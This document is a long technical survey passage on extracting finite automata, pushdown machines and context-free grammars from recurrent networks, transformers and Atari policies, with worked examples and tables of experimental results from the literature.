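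One reason random testing missed these errors is that uniform sampling rarely produces anything resembling a legal string. With an alphabet of 38 symbols, only about one random string in two million ends in ".net". A 400-second random search on the email network found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

Second, the test strings came from the same generators as the training strings. Half were legal, and most of the illegal ones were altered copies of legal strings. A kind of string that is rare in the training data is therefore just as rare in the test data, and more data of the same kind may not help much. Weiss and colleagues cite a network by Gorman and Sproat that learned to convert numbers into words. It made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made a few on a separate set of 240,000.

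Besides counterexamples, the number of states can reveal an error. L* never proposes a DFA with more states than the network's language requires. If the proposed DFA has more states than the target's minimal DFA, the network's language must therefore differ from the target, even if the extraction runs out of time. *Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2022), a thesis that extends this work, reports results for GRUs trained on ten random ten-state DFAs over three letters. With hidden size 100, test accuracy rounded to 100%, but the extracted DFAs had 23 states on average, so at least one of the networks contained an error. With hidden size 500, the extracted DFAs had exactly ten states on average.

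### Networks that are often wrong

The number of states grows much faster when a network has learned its target badly. Weiss trained 40 networks on random DFAs with ten states over ten letters, and they classified only 74% to 79% of test strings correctly. Each figure below is an average over ten networks, and agreement is with the network on its training strings:

| Network, hidden size | Accuracy on the target | States after 50 seconds | States after 1,000 seconds | Agreement after 50 seconds | Agreement after 1,000 seconds |
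|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 74% | 116 | 810 | 85% | 90% |
| LSTM, 100 | 78% | 113 | 728 | 77% | 83% |
| GRU, 50 | 75% | 132 | 830 | 86% | 90% |
| GRU, 100 | 79% | 141 | 780 | 77% | 82% |

Running the extraction twenty times as long produced six or seven times as many states but raised agreement by only four to six points. The accuracy column shows roughly how well the ten-state target would describe each network. For the networks with hidden size 100, the DFAs with more than 100 states extracted after 50 seconds described the network no better than the target would.

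Extending the observation table took most of the time. A search for a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but every 1,000-second extraction spent at least 314 seconds processing a single counterexample, so faster searches would not have helped much.

Clustering keeps the automaton small, but it doesn't always recover the target from a flawed network. Weiss applied k-means to LSTMs with hidden size 50 that had learned ten-state targets with 91% accuracy. The resulting DFAs averaged about six states and agreed with the networks on only 67% of training strings. The target would have agreed with the networks far more often, so the clustering had introduced additional errors.

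### Machines that outperform their networks

Smoothing away a network's errors sometimes recovers the grammar, and the DFA then outperforms the network. Some of the DFAs that Giles and colleagues extracted in the early 1990s did this. Wang and colleagues measured this during training. After ten passes through the data for Tomita 3, a network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings of length 200. The DFA extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly.

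Independent errors cannot explain such a large drop in accuracy. If the network had the same small chance of error at every symbol, 99% accuracy on strings of 15 symbols would imply about 87% on strings of 200. Nearly all random strings of that length are illegal in Tomita 3, so the network must have accepted most of the illegal ones.

Drift in the hidden states is a likely cause of the network's errors on long strings. A DFA cannot leave its dead state, but a network's hidden state may gradually move out of the rejecting region as more symbols arrive. Small deviations cannot accumulate in the extracted DFA because it stores only the name of its current state. If the groups of hidden states and the transitions between them are correct for short strings, they remain correct for long ones.

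This advantage depends on the network first learning the right transitions. For Tomita 4, the networks reached 98% to 99% accuracy on short strings after 10 to 30 passes, but the extracted DFAs classified less than 1% of long strings correctly. Extraction gave the correct DFA only from 40 passes on. For Tomita 5, extraction gave a correct DFA only once the network had stopped making mistakes.

Such a DFA is useful to someone who wants the grammar, but someone who keeps using the network may wrongly conclude from it that the network is reliable on long inputs.

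Query learning can remove errors too, depending on whether they have a pattern. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, took several hundred random DFAs, disturbed their answers, and tried to learn the originals from the disturbed versions. They used the algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani with random strings in place of equivalence queries, and limited the number of rounds. For an original A, a disturbed version M and a learned DFA E, they calculated

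information gain = d(A, M) / d(A, E),

where d is the probability that two machines disagree on a random string. A value above 1 means that the learned DFA is closer to the original than the disturbed version is.

When the disturbance flipped answers or replaced letters at random, the learned DFA was very often closer to the original than to the disturbed version, but it was closer to the disturbed version when the errors depended on a second machine that counts symbols. Errors based on a count follow a pattern that the learner can reproduce with a few more states, while random errors have no such pattern. The flaw in the worked example is of the second kind. A trained network's errors may often be too, since they come from a fixed computation, but this experiment did not include trained networks.

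### Keeping the machine small

One option is to stop early and keep the current DFA. Ye and colleagues found that they could reduce the size further by returning an earlier DFA that was close enough to the final one. For the poorly trained networks in Weiss's experiment, stopping after 50 seconds instead of 1,000 would have reduced agreement only slightly. But stopping early misses every error the search would have found later. For the digit network, it could have returned the target without revealing that the network accepts aca11.

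Another option is to tolerate a small rate of disagreement. In the worked example, the three-state DFA disagrees with the network on about 0.05% of random 15-symbol strings, so it would pass a check that allows 0.1%. This keeps random mistakes from adding states, which matters when the training labels contain errors. *DeepDFA* (2024) tested this with 1% of the labels wrong. For one ten-state target, L* extraction produced more than 100 states, though it was more accurate than the paper's own method for learning automata. However, tolerance also leaves rare systematic errors out of the extracted automaton, and those may be the ones an attacker could exploit.

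A third option is to require agreement only up to a certain length. In the worked example, three states are enough for all strings of up to eleven symbols, and checking all of them would prove it. But raising the limit to twelve symbols requires all 13 states. Exhaustive checking also takes much more computation with larger alphabets. The 38 symbols of the email language form about three billion strings of up to six symbols. Agreement up to the length limit also does not rule out drift on longer strings.

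Researchers can also publish a small DFA and list its known disagreements with the network. For the worked example, the three-state machine and the sentence "it also accepts two zeros after ten or more ones" are easier to understand than the 13-state table. The description should include the disagreement rate and the strings used to measure it. However, software cannot verify the network's properties from the small DFA alone, and the list contains only the errors someone has found.

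## What can be extracted from networks that count or use a stack?

Networks can learn languages that no DFA accepts, and extracting DFAs from such a network produces a series of ever larger machines. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the language of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A DFA can keep count only through its states. To be correct up to n = k, it needs k + 1 states for the number of a's read, k states for the number of b's still missing, and a dead state. The total is 22 states for n up to 10 and 100 states for n up to 49, and no fixed number is enough for every n.

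Balanced brackets behave similarly. With one kind of bracket, a DFA that is correct up to nesting depth k needs k + 2 states. With two kinds, such as ( and [, its states must record which brackets are open and in what order, which takes 2^(k+1) states, or 2,048 for depth 10.

L* then extends its DFA by roughly one level at a time, as in the parentheses experiment of Weiss and colleagues, until it reaches its time limit or the depth at which the network fails. L* with random equivalence checks tends to stop early. In a thesis on this version of L*, Zuurmond found that it learned regular languages accurately but performed poorly on context-free ones.

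Other formalisms can describe these languages compactly at every depth. A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. A pushdown automaton instead has a stack, and can read only the top symbol, remove it (pop) or add a new one above it (push). A context-free grammar generates strings by replacing symbols. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb can turn S into aSb, then aaSbb, then aaabbb. Together they generate aⁿbⁿ for every n ≥ 1. Context-free grammars and pushdown automata describe the same class of languages. One counter is enough for aⁿbⁿ and for balanced brackets of one kind, but not of two kinds, because ([)] has the right number of each bracket in the wrong order.

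### Counting in an LSTM

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018), Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs and networks with ReLU units can count without bound, while GRUs and simple recurrent networks remain finite-state. The results hold for networks with finite precision and computation time proportional to the length of the input.

The reason lies in how each network updates its memory. An LSTM computes each memory cell as

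c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g,

where f and i lie between 0 and 1 and g lies between −1 and 1. If f and i are 1, and g is 1 for every a and −1 for every b, the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of the old value and a new value between −1 and 1, so its hidden state never leaves that interval. At finite precision, the interval contains only finitely many distinguishable values. A simple network squashes its hidden state into a bounded range too.

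Weiss and colleagues plotted the values of the LSTM's memory cells and the GRU's hidden units against input position. Individual cells in the trained LSTM had specialised in counting, but the GRU had no such units. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls the result particularly interesting because people often treat the GRU as an equally powerful network that needs less computation.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about GRUs but proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as DFAs. The two results probably use different definitions of finite precision. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so an LSTM counter stops there, and an exact DFA for it would need millions of states.

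Counting and using a stack are different abilities, so *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) examines simple counting languages and, separately, whether networks can learn two kinds of brackets by imitating a pushdown automaton. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, review several such experiments. In most of them, accuracy was much lower on strings that were longer or deeper than the training strings. In one, the number of hidden units in an LSTM had to grow exponentially with depth to keep the error within 5%. But according to a later theoretical result, which experiments support, a network needs only 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units for k kinds of brackets and depth m, or 20 units for two kinds and depth 10. A small network can therefore represent deep nesting, even if training often fails to find the solution.

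### Counting with fixed points

Networks without an unbounded memory cell can still count up to some limit. Wiles and colleagues describe simple recurrent networks with two hidden units that predict the next symbol in a sequence of aⁿbⁿ strings. The first b of each string is unpredictable, but the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string are predictable.

In one such network, the symbol a has an attractive fixed point at (0.44, 0.03). Each further a moves the hidden state closer to this point, so the remaining distance depends on how many a's have occurred. The first b moves the hidden state close to a second fixed point at (0.05, 0.41), which repels it. Each later b moves it farther away, and the last one moves it across the boundary beyond which the network predicts an a.

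For this to work, each b must undo the effect of one a. Near the fixed points, each a multiplies the distance by about −0.775 and each b by about −1.36. The minus signs mean that the hidden state jumps across the fixed point at each step. The product of the two factors is 1.05, close to the 1 that exact counting requires.

This kind of counter needs more precision as the count grows. If each a multiplies a distance by 0.775, fifty a's shrink it to about three millionths of its original size, and an error of that size in the hidden state erases the count. In an LSTM, the counts 50 and 51 are as far apart as 1 and 2. Wiles and colleagues accept that their networks are not robust in the sense of Casey's theorem, and compare the networks to people, who know the grammar of nested sentences but lose track of very deep ones.

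Their main evidence that the networks learned more than a finite list is generalisation. After training on n = 1 to 11, many networks were also correct for n = 12 and 13, and one was correct up to 18. A DFA with states only for the training strings would have failed at 12. Most of these gains are small, but a different training method, which keeps a weight change only if it improves predictions, allowed one network to jump from n = 42 to n = 49. A DFA with 100 states could describe that network, but Wiles and colleagues prefer to describe it by its two fixed points and the rates around them. This description is shorter and also explains why the network handles strings longer than those it was trained on.

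The same mechanism extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no pushdown automaton recognises. As the trained networks process the b's, they count down along one direction of the hidden space to check the b's against the a's, and count up along another so that the c's can be checked next.

Backpropagation repeatedly found and lost the solution for aⁿbⁿ. The best weights lie close to values at which an attractive fixed point becomes repelling, so a small update there can change the network's behaviour completely.

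### From a series of DFAs to a grammar

Yellin and Weiss treat the unending series of DFAs as data. They assume that each DFA that L* proposes extends the previous one by applying some rule of an unknown grammar, and they try to recover the rules. For aⁿbⁿ, an ideal series begins like this:

| DFA | Strings it accepts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | a path that reads a, then b |
| 2 | ab, aabb | another ab path between the a and the b |
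| 3 | ab, aabb, aaabbb | another ab path inside the one just added |

The repeated piece is a pattern, a small automaton with one entry and one exit. A pattern can consist of two parts that meet at a join state, which for ab is the state between the a and the b. New patterns may attach only at join states or at the start state. The algorithm compares each DFA with the next:

1. Follow the same strings through both DFAs and mark the states of the later one that have a counterpart in the earlier one.
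2. Treat the unmarked states and transitions as the new pattern.
3. Find the older pattern whose join state is the point where the new one attaches.
4. Record the rule that the new pattern may occur at that join.

The series in the table gives the rule that ab may occur between the a and the b of another ab. Another algorithm converts the rules to a grammar, which here is equivalent to S → ab and S → aSb. Yellin and Weiss prove that if some set of rules generates the series without anything superfluous, their algorithm finds it.

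In real series, the first few DFAs usually have the wrong structure, L* may apply several rules in one step, and mistakes by the network or by L* add wrong patterns. Wrong patterns rarely repeat, so the algorithm ignores any pattern that appears only once.

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. For each one, they trained a small LSTM with two layers of 10 hidden units on samples from the grammar, turned it into an acceptor with a probability threshold, and ran L* for up to 1,000 seconds:

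| Languages | Correct grammars | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| n copies of X, then n copies of Y (6 languages) | 4 | 2 wrong |
| balanced brackets of two, three or four kinds | 2 | 1 partly correct (three kinds) |
| brackets that are longer expressions, such as abcde and vwxyz (2 languages) | 1 | 1 wrong |
| variants, such as brackets with neutral symbols in between (4 languages) | 3 | 1 wrong |

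Three of the four wrong grammars involved alternatives of more than one symbol, such as "ab or cd". L* added one alternative in one DFA and the other in the next, so the algorithm could not combine them into one rule. Alternatives of a single symbol, such as "a or b", did not cause this problem. In the fourth case, the DFAs required a d between every pair of brackets, although the d was optional in the target.

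The threshold of two appearances is fragile. For the language with three kinds of brackets, a wrong pattern appeared twice and added a wrong rule to the grammar. Raising the threshold removed it. But in one of the successful cases, brackets with neutral symbols, the only correct pattern also appeared twice, so the higher threshold would have removed it too.

These successes are evidence that the method recovers the targets, but not that the extracted grammars match the networks' behavior. Yellin and Weiss compared each grammar with its target by hand, and they want the grammar to extend to greater depths than the network can handle. An LSTM with so few units probably fails at some depth, and the grammar does not reproduce that failure.

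The rules also cannot express every context-free language. Palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abcba, are one exception.

### Treating strings as trees

In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), Barbot and colleagues learn visibly pushdown grammars, in which each symbol's effect on the stack is fixed before learning begins. An opening bracket always pushes, a closing bracket always pops, and other symbols leave the stack alone, so the nesting is visible in the input. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021), two of Barbot's co-workers, note in a comment on the work that this excludes palindromes, in which the same letter has to push in the first half and pop in the second.

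With the roles fixed, one can write any balanced string as a tree. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds the string inside the pair, and the right branch holds the closing bracket and, below it, the string that follows the pair. The empty string is a leaf.

A tree automaton starts at the leaves and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and on the states directly below it. For one kind of bracket, two states are enough:

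- A leaf is "balanced".
- A closing bracket above a "balanced" node is "closed".
- An opening bracket with "balanced" on its left and "closed" on its right is "balanced".

The automaton accepts if the top node is "balanced" and rejects any tree these rules do not cover. It works at every depth because the tree stores the nesting that a DFA would have to store in its states.

An extension of L* to trees answers each membership query by converting the tree back into a string and running the network on it. Barbot and colleagues searched for counterexamples using both random strings and a guided search through the network's hidden states. They describe their results on networks from the literature as good but preliminary.

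da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replace this search with random trees, in the manner of PAC learning. Their version needs only accept-or-reject answers, so it also works on transformers. They point out a blind spot in the original method, which answers "no" for every tree that does not encode a balanced string, without running the network on it. A network that accepts "(()" would therefore yield the same grammar as one that rejects it.

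Their version can run the network on such strings too. As a check, they applied it to 15 grammars that Barbot and colleagues had used as targets. It tried 24,228 trees that encode unbalanced strings, and the targets correctly rejected all of them. The result was very different for a transformer trained on one kind of bracket:

| Learner | Unbalanced trees tried | Accepted by the transformer | States in the tree automaton |
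|---|---|---|---|
| answers "no" for unbalanced strings | 78 | 33 | 2 |
| uses the transformer's answers | 12,001 | 9,535 | 53 |

The transformer accepted many strings with too many opening or closing brackets, but the learner that ignored the unbalanced strings still returned exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. Anyone who saw only that grammar would conclude that the transformer had learned its target. The 79% rate in the second row doesn't estimate the transformer's error rate on unbalanced strings in general, because the learner's progress determined which trees it tried, and several trees can encode the same string.

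The larger automaton is also hard to read. The grammar that da Silva and Yovine derived from it has 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicates. They could not simply minimise the automaton, because a visibly pushdown language generally has no unique smallest one. Two DFAs can be compared by minimising both and checking whether the results match, but there is no equivalent test for context-free grammars, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two of them generate the same language.

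### Networks with an external stack

A network that operates a real stack makes extraction easier, because the stack already has the form that a pushdown automaton needs. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) connected a recurrent network to a stack and let it push or pop fractions of a symbol, since gradient training needs continuous actions. At each step, the network receives the input symbol, its own hidden state and the top of the stack, and outputs an action between −1 and 1. The combined system accepts a string if, at the end, a particular unit is on and the stack is nearly empty.

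To extract a discrete machine, they rounded actions above 0.5 to a full push, actions below −0.5 to a full pop, and the rest to no action. They grouped the hidden states by clustering or equal intervals, then tried every input symbol from every combination of state and stack top they reached. Standard DFA minimisation can shrink the extracted machine if each combination of input symbol, stack top and action is treated as a single symbol.

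They extracted correct machines for three languages:

- **Balanced parentheses.** The network learned from 50 strings and classified all strings of up to 20 symbols correctly, but its errors accumulated on longer ones. The extracted machine correctly classified all the sampled strings of 50 to 100 symbols that the network had got wrong.
- **1ⁿ0ⁿ.** After several rounds of retraining on its mistakes, the network classified all 2,097,150 strings of up to 20 symbols correctly. Only ten of those strings belong to the language, so the figure sounds stronger than it is. The extracted machine has four states after minimisation.
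- **Palindromes with a marker in the middle.** The network made four errors on 29,523 strings. The rounded version made none on more than 21 million, and minimisation reduced it to seven states.

One of the four errors shows what rounding corrects. While reading ababcbaba, the network pushed and popped slightly less than whole symbols, so at the ninth and last symbol the top of its stack was 65% a and 35% b instead of pure a. It popped too little, ended with symbols left on the stack, and rejected a legal string. On long strings, the extracted machine, like many extracted DFAs, describes the grammar better than it describes the network.

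The palindrome machine also depends on a stopping rule imposed from outside the network. Sun and colleagues trained the network to enter a trap state as soon as a string could no longer be legal, and when they tested the rounded version, they stopped reading the string once the network entered that state. Without this rule, some illegal strings led out of the trap again. The extracted diagram shows no exit from the trap because the researchers assumed there was none.

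Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, made the stack digital from the start and also rounded the states and actions inside the network. They report that for two kinds of brackets, programming rules of the target grammar into the network before training was critical for it to converge and to generalise to longer strings. Some of the rules in a machine extracted from such a network may therefore be the ones the researchers put in.

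## Can a network be made discrete before extraction?

A network whose hidden state can take only finitely many values is already a finite automaton, so one can read off its states and transitions without choosing a partition. To build such a network, some researchers constrain it during training so that it has few possible hidden states. Others take a network trained with continuous values and insert components that round those values.

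### Rounding hidden states during training

In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth first trained ordinary second-order networks on four of the Tomita languages and a simple vending machine, using strings of at most 10 to 20 symbols. The hidden states formed clear clusters, but the clusters merged on much longer strings in 14 of 15 networks, not counting the vending machine.

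Rounding the hidden values after training does not solve this. In one example, it reduced a network's accuracy on its training strings from 100% to 85%, because training had placed the clusters without regard to the rounding threshold. Zeng and colleagues therefore rounded during training as well. Each hidden unit computes its usual value between 0 and 1, then outputs 0.8 if that value is at least 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise.

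In the running example's invented two-unit network, cutting each coordinate at 0.5 gave the four groups P, Q, R and S. With rounding, each group would shrink to a single point, such as (0.2, 0.2) for P and (0.8, 0.2) for Q. Breadth-first search tries only one vector per cell, and each cell would contain only one, so the search would return exactly the automaton the network implements. Small errors also could not accumulate, because the next rounding would remove them.

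Networks with discrete units are hard to train because a step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its gradient doesn't show which way to change the weights. Suppose a unit outputs 0.8 when its total input is above 0 and 0.2 when it is below. At an input of 0.2, its sigmoid value is 0.55 and it outputs 0.8. Lowering the input to 0.1 leaves the output at 0.8, so the true gradient is zero, even though an input below 0 would switch the output to 0.2. Zeng and colleagues instead use the slope of the sigmoid, which is about 0.25 here. This "pseudo-gradient" points towards the threshold and shrinks as the input moves away from it, although it is not the gradient of the network's actual error.

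For the fourth Tomita language, their trained network used six distinct points, which minimization reduced to the correct four-state DFA. They report similar results for the other languages. The rounded networks needed about 30% more passes through the training data than ordinary ones. This comparison is rough because the ordinary networks could stop training once every error was below 0.2, while the rounded ones had to classify every training string without error. Rounding also doesn't ensure that the network learns the right automaton, and a network that learns a wrong one will reproduce it on strings of any length.

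### Soft choices that become hard

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, object that rigid rounding makes the error surface flat in places and discontinuous in others, so training has to rely on heuristics such as the pseudo-gradient. Their architecture, DOLCE, keeps every step smooth until late in training. It treats each hidden state h as one of a finite set of true states c₁, …, c_T that noise has disturbed. The noise has a Gaussian distribution with a spread σᵢ around each true state, and qᵢ is the prior probability of state i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that h came from cᵢ is

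wᵢ ∝ qᵢ σᵢ^(−H) exp(−‖h − cᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where H is the number of hidden units. DOLCE replaces h by the weighted average Σ wᵢcᵢ and continues from there.

Suppose a single hidden unit has two equally likely true states, at 0.1 and 0.9, and its hidden state is 0.3. With a spread of 0.4, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the average is 0.32, so the hidden state barely moves. With a spread of 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the first state, and the hidden state moves to 0.1. DOLCE ties the spread to the training error, so the choice of state becomes sharper as the network improves. Gradient descent adjusts the true states' positions, spreads and priors together with the network's weights. An added penalty on the entropy of the priors is lowest when one state has all the probability, so it tends to eliminate unnecessary states.

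Das and Mozer compared DOLCE with an ordinary network, rigid rounding during training, and clustering after training. They used 50 to 150 training strings per Tomita language and 3,000 test strings. DOLCE generalised better than all three. They replaced every run that failed to fit its training set, whichever method it used, so the comparison does not show which method trains most reliably.

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a similar idea with gated networks. After each symbol, an ordinary recurrent cell proposes a vector u. The network compares u with k learned centroids s₁, …, s_k and computes

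αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ),  h = Σ αᵢsᵢ.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the centroid with the highest score. If two centroids have scores 1.0 and 0.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1. Wang and Niepert prove that, as τ approaches zero, a network whose only memory is h behaves like a DFA.

The network can also pick a single centroid at random with probabilities αᵢ, which makes it a probabilistic automaton, but gradients cannot pass through a random draw. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) describes a workaround that adds random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the scores and then applies the same smooth formula. At low temperatures, the result is almost a random draw of one centroid, but it still changes smoothly with the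 scores.

Wang and Niepert tested their method on GRUs with 100 units and 50 centroids. They recovered the correct minimal DFA for Tomita 1 to 4 and 7, with a negligible difference in training time. They did not try 5 and 6, because the ordinary GRU had not reached perfect training accuracy on them within an hour. Those are the two languages that require counting symbols over the whole string, so the test covers only the easier part of the benchmark. They trained at τ = 1, where the hidden state is still a mixture of centroids, so to obtain a DFA they assigned each step to its most probable centroid and kept the most frequent transitions, as methods that cluster after training do. The theorem guarantees an exact match only in the limit, although in their example for Tomita 1 the transitions at τ = 1 were already almost those of a DFA.

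In an LSTM, this method leaves the memory cells continuous. Wang and Niepert use this deliberately. They want the LSTM to behave like a pushdown automaton, with few discrete states and a separate memory for counting. They trained LSTMs with five centroids on balanced parentheses up to depth 5, and measured how many test strings each misclassified:

| Test strings | Ordinary LSTM | With centroids | With centroids and peepholes |
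|---|---|---|---|
| depth 1 to 10, length up to 100 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| depth 10 to 20, length up to 100 | 33.4% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| depth 20, length up to 1,000 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Peepholes are extra connections that let the memory cells influence the gates. Centroids alone helped little and raised the error on shallow strings. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary LSTM with peepholes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the centroids. With less training data, the best variant still misclassified 38% of the deepest strings. The centroids also no longer give a complete list of the network's states, so one cannot read a DFA directly from such a network.

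### Noise as a constraint

Casey's theorem implies that a network that tolerates bounded noise must keep the hidden states for different DFA states apart. Training with noise is therefore a way to encourage discrete states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function and found that hidden units tended to saturate, moving to the ends of their range.

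Saturation protects against noise because the activation curve is flat at its ends. An input error of 0.1 changes a sigmoid unit's output by 0.025 in the middle of the curve, but by only 0.0006 at an input of 5. In the saturated networks, the hidden states formed clusters with deterministic transitions, and the networks returned to these clusters after random disturbances. Oliva and Lago-Fernández report stable behaviour on arbitrarily long strings. Training with noise requires no list of states or rounding step, but the network remains continuous, so the DFA still has to be extracted by grouping hidden states.

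### Training the automaton itself

Elena Umili and Roberto Capobianco go further in *DeepDFA* and replace the recurrent cell with a table of transition probabilities. The hidden state h is a list of probabilities, one for each automaton state, and reading the symbol x multiplies it by that symbol's matrix:

h(t) = h(t−1) T(x(t)),  probability of acceptance = h · v.

This is the WFA formula restricted to probabilities. A softmax with temperature τ produces each row of T, and a sigmoid with the same temperature produces v, the probability that each state accepts. At low temperatures, each row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it is an entry in a DFA's transition table.

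Starting at a low temperature can prevent the network from learning, so Umili and Capobianco start with a temperature τ of 1 and multiply it by 0.999 after each pass through the training data. They train for at most 200 passes, so τ never falls below about 0.82. They then evaluate the table at a temperature close to zero. Part of the step to a discrete machine therefore still happens after training, although they say that the network becomes the DFA, with no gap between the two. As evidence that this does no harm, they report that the continuous and discrete versions already had the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8.

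The method recovered all seven Tomita languages with the right number of states. On random targets with 30 states and a three-letter alphabet, the DFAs from the best five of ten runs classified all test strings correctly and had 28 states on average. On the same targets, L* extraction from separately trained recurrent networks gave DFAs with 373 states and 62% accuracy, and an exact search for the smallest consistent DFA ran out of memory. But L* reproduces its network's mistakes, so its large, inaccurate DFAs may accurately describe badly trained networks.

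DeepDFA needs many spare states during training. For one 20-state target, it worked best when given at least 70 states, and minimization then removed most of them. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of states, so a model with 200 states and a three-letter alphabet has about 120,000 weights.

Transformers have no single hidden state to make discrete. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes transformers that pass each layer's information through a limited set of discrete codes. One test used sequences from a finite-state machine whose states had two-digit names. The transformer received one digit at a time, so it had to work out the current state from the digits before it could predict the next state. Some of the codes corresponded to states of the machine. When the researchers replaced only these codes with those of another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely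 to those for that state. This is good evidence that the network uses the codes, but an automaton also requires a transition table.

Automata can also serve as a starting point for training. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, work with state-space models, recurrent networks whose hidden state changes linearly. In their basic form, these compute

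x(t+1) = A x(t) + B μ(t),  y(t) = C x(t),

where x is the hidden state, μ the input and y the output. Fishell and colleagues prove that such a model can reproduce any Moore machine. Each state becomes a vector with a single 1, A is the identity matrix, and μ encodes the current state together with the current symbol. Each column of B then holds the difference between the next state and the present one. In the running example, with A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), the column for reading 0 in state A is (−1, 1, 0), and adding it to (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 0). The construction depends on including the state in the input, since a purely linear update cannot make the effect of a symbol depend on the state.

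They used this to learn arbiters, programs that decide which of several clients may use a shared resource. They set the initial weights from an automaton for a standard arbiter and added random noise. The models then had to learn that no client may receive more than three grants above the average, a rule that requires unbounded counting. Models initialised this way reached 90% accuracy 243 passes earlier on average than randomly initialised ones. Some of the larger models ran out of memory on a 10-gigabyte graphics card because their inputs need an entry for every pair of state and symbol. The initial automaton also no longer describes the network once the network has learned a rule that the automaton lacks.

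Without such a start, a state-space model learned to reproduce one automaton perfectly, but its hidden states clustered only partly by automaton state, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But Fishell and colleagues reduced the hidden states to two dimensions before clustering them, and states that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full space.

### Inserting discrete codes into a trained policy

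None of these methods explains a network already trained without constraints. Training a discrete network from scratch can also fail on harder tasks. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not train one to play Atari video games, although ordinary recurrent networks learned to play them well. They instead trained an ordinary network first and then made it discrete.

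Their networks are policies, which choose an action at each step and learn from rewards. A policy for an Atari game receives an image, reduces it to a list of features, updates its hidden state, and selects an action such as moving left. Both the features and the hidden state are continuous, so extraction has to discretise both. Koul and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features and hidden states. For the Atari games, they sometimes replaced its actions with random ones to obtain more varied data.
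2. Train two autoencoders, one for the features and one for the hidden states. An autoencoder compresses a vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from it. Every entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that features and hidden states pass through the codes on their way to the next computation.
4. If the policy now plays worse, fine-tune it to match the original network's action probabilities on recorded games.
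5. Run the policy again, treat each distinct hidden-state code as a state and each distinct feature code as an input symbol, and record the transitions. Minimize the resulting Moore machine, whose labels are the actions.

The rounding again blocks gradients. As in the self-clustering network, training uses the rounded values in the forward direction and ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. The units before the rounding step use the activation

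φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat around x = 0. With an ordinary tanh, only a narrow range of inputs would give values near 0, and the networks would have difficulty learning to use the middle value.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. The best action depended only on the current observation in one task, only on the number of steps taken in another, and on both in the third. They tried four combinations of code sizes on each task and obtained the exact minimal machine in 11 of the 12 cases. On the Tomita languages, 16-entry codes gave the correct machine for all but the sixth. Shorter codes also failed on the fifth, producing a machine with 115 states instead of four.

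### What the Atari machines showed about memory

The table gives the results for six Atari games with the same code sizes throughout. Observations are distinct feature codes, and the arrows show the effect of minimization:

| Game | Score of original network | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 → 4 | 374 → 12 |
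| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 → 8 | 1,502 → 29 |

The minimized machines scored the same as the fine-tuned networks. In Pong, minimization reduced 380 states to four, and the other code sizes gave three states, one for each action. Koul and colleagues examined a three-state machine and found that each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the Pong policy did not need memory. In Freeway and Bowling, the machines had only one observation, so those policies ignored the image. The Freeway policy always moved up, and the Bowling policy played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop. The policies for the other three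 games apparently used both memory and observations.

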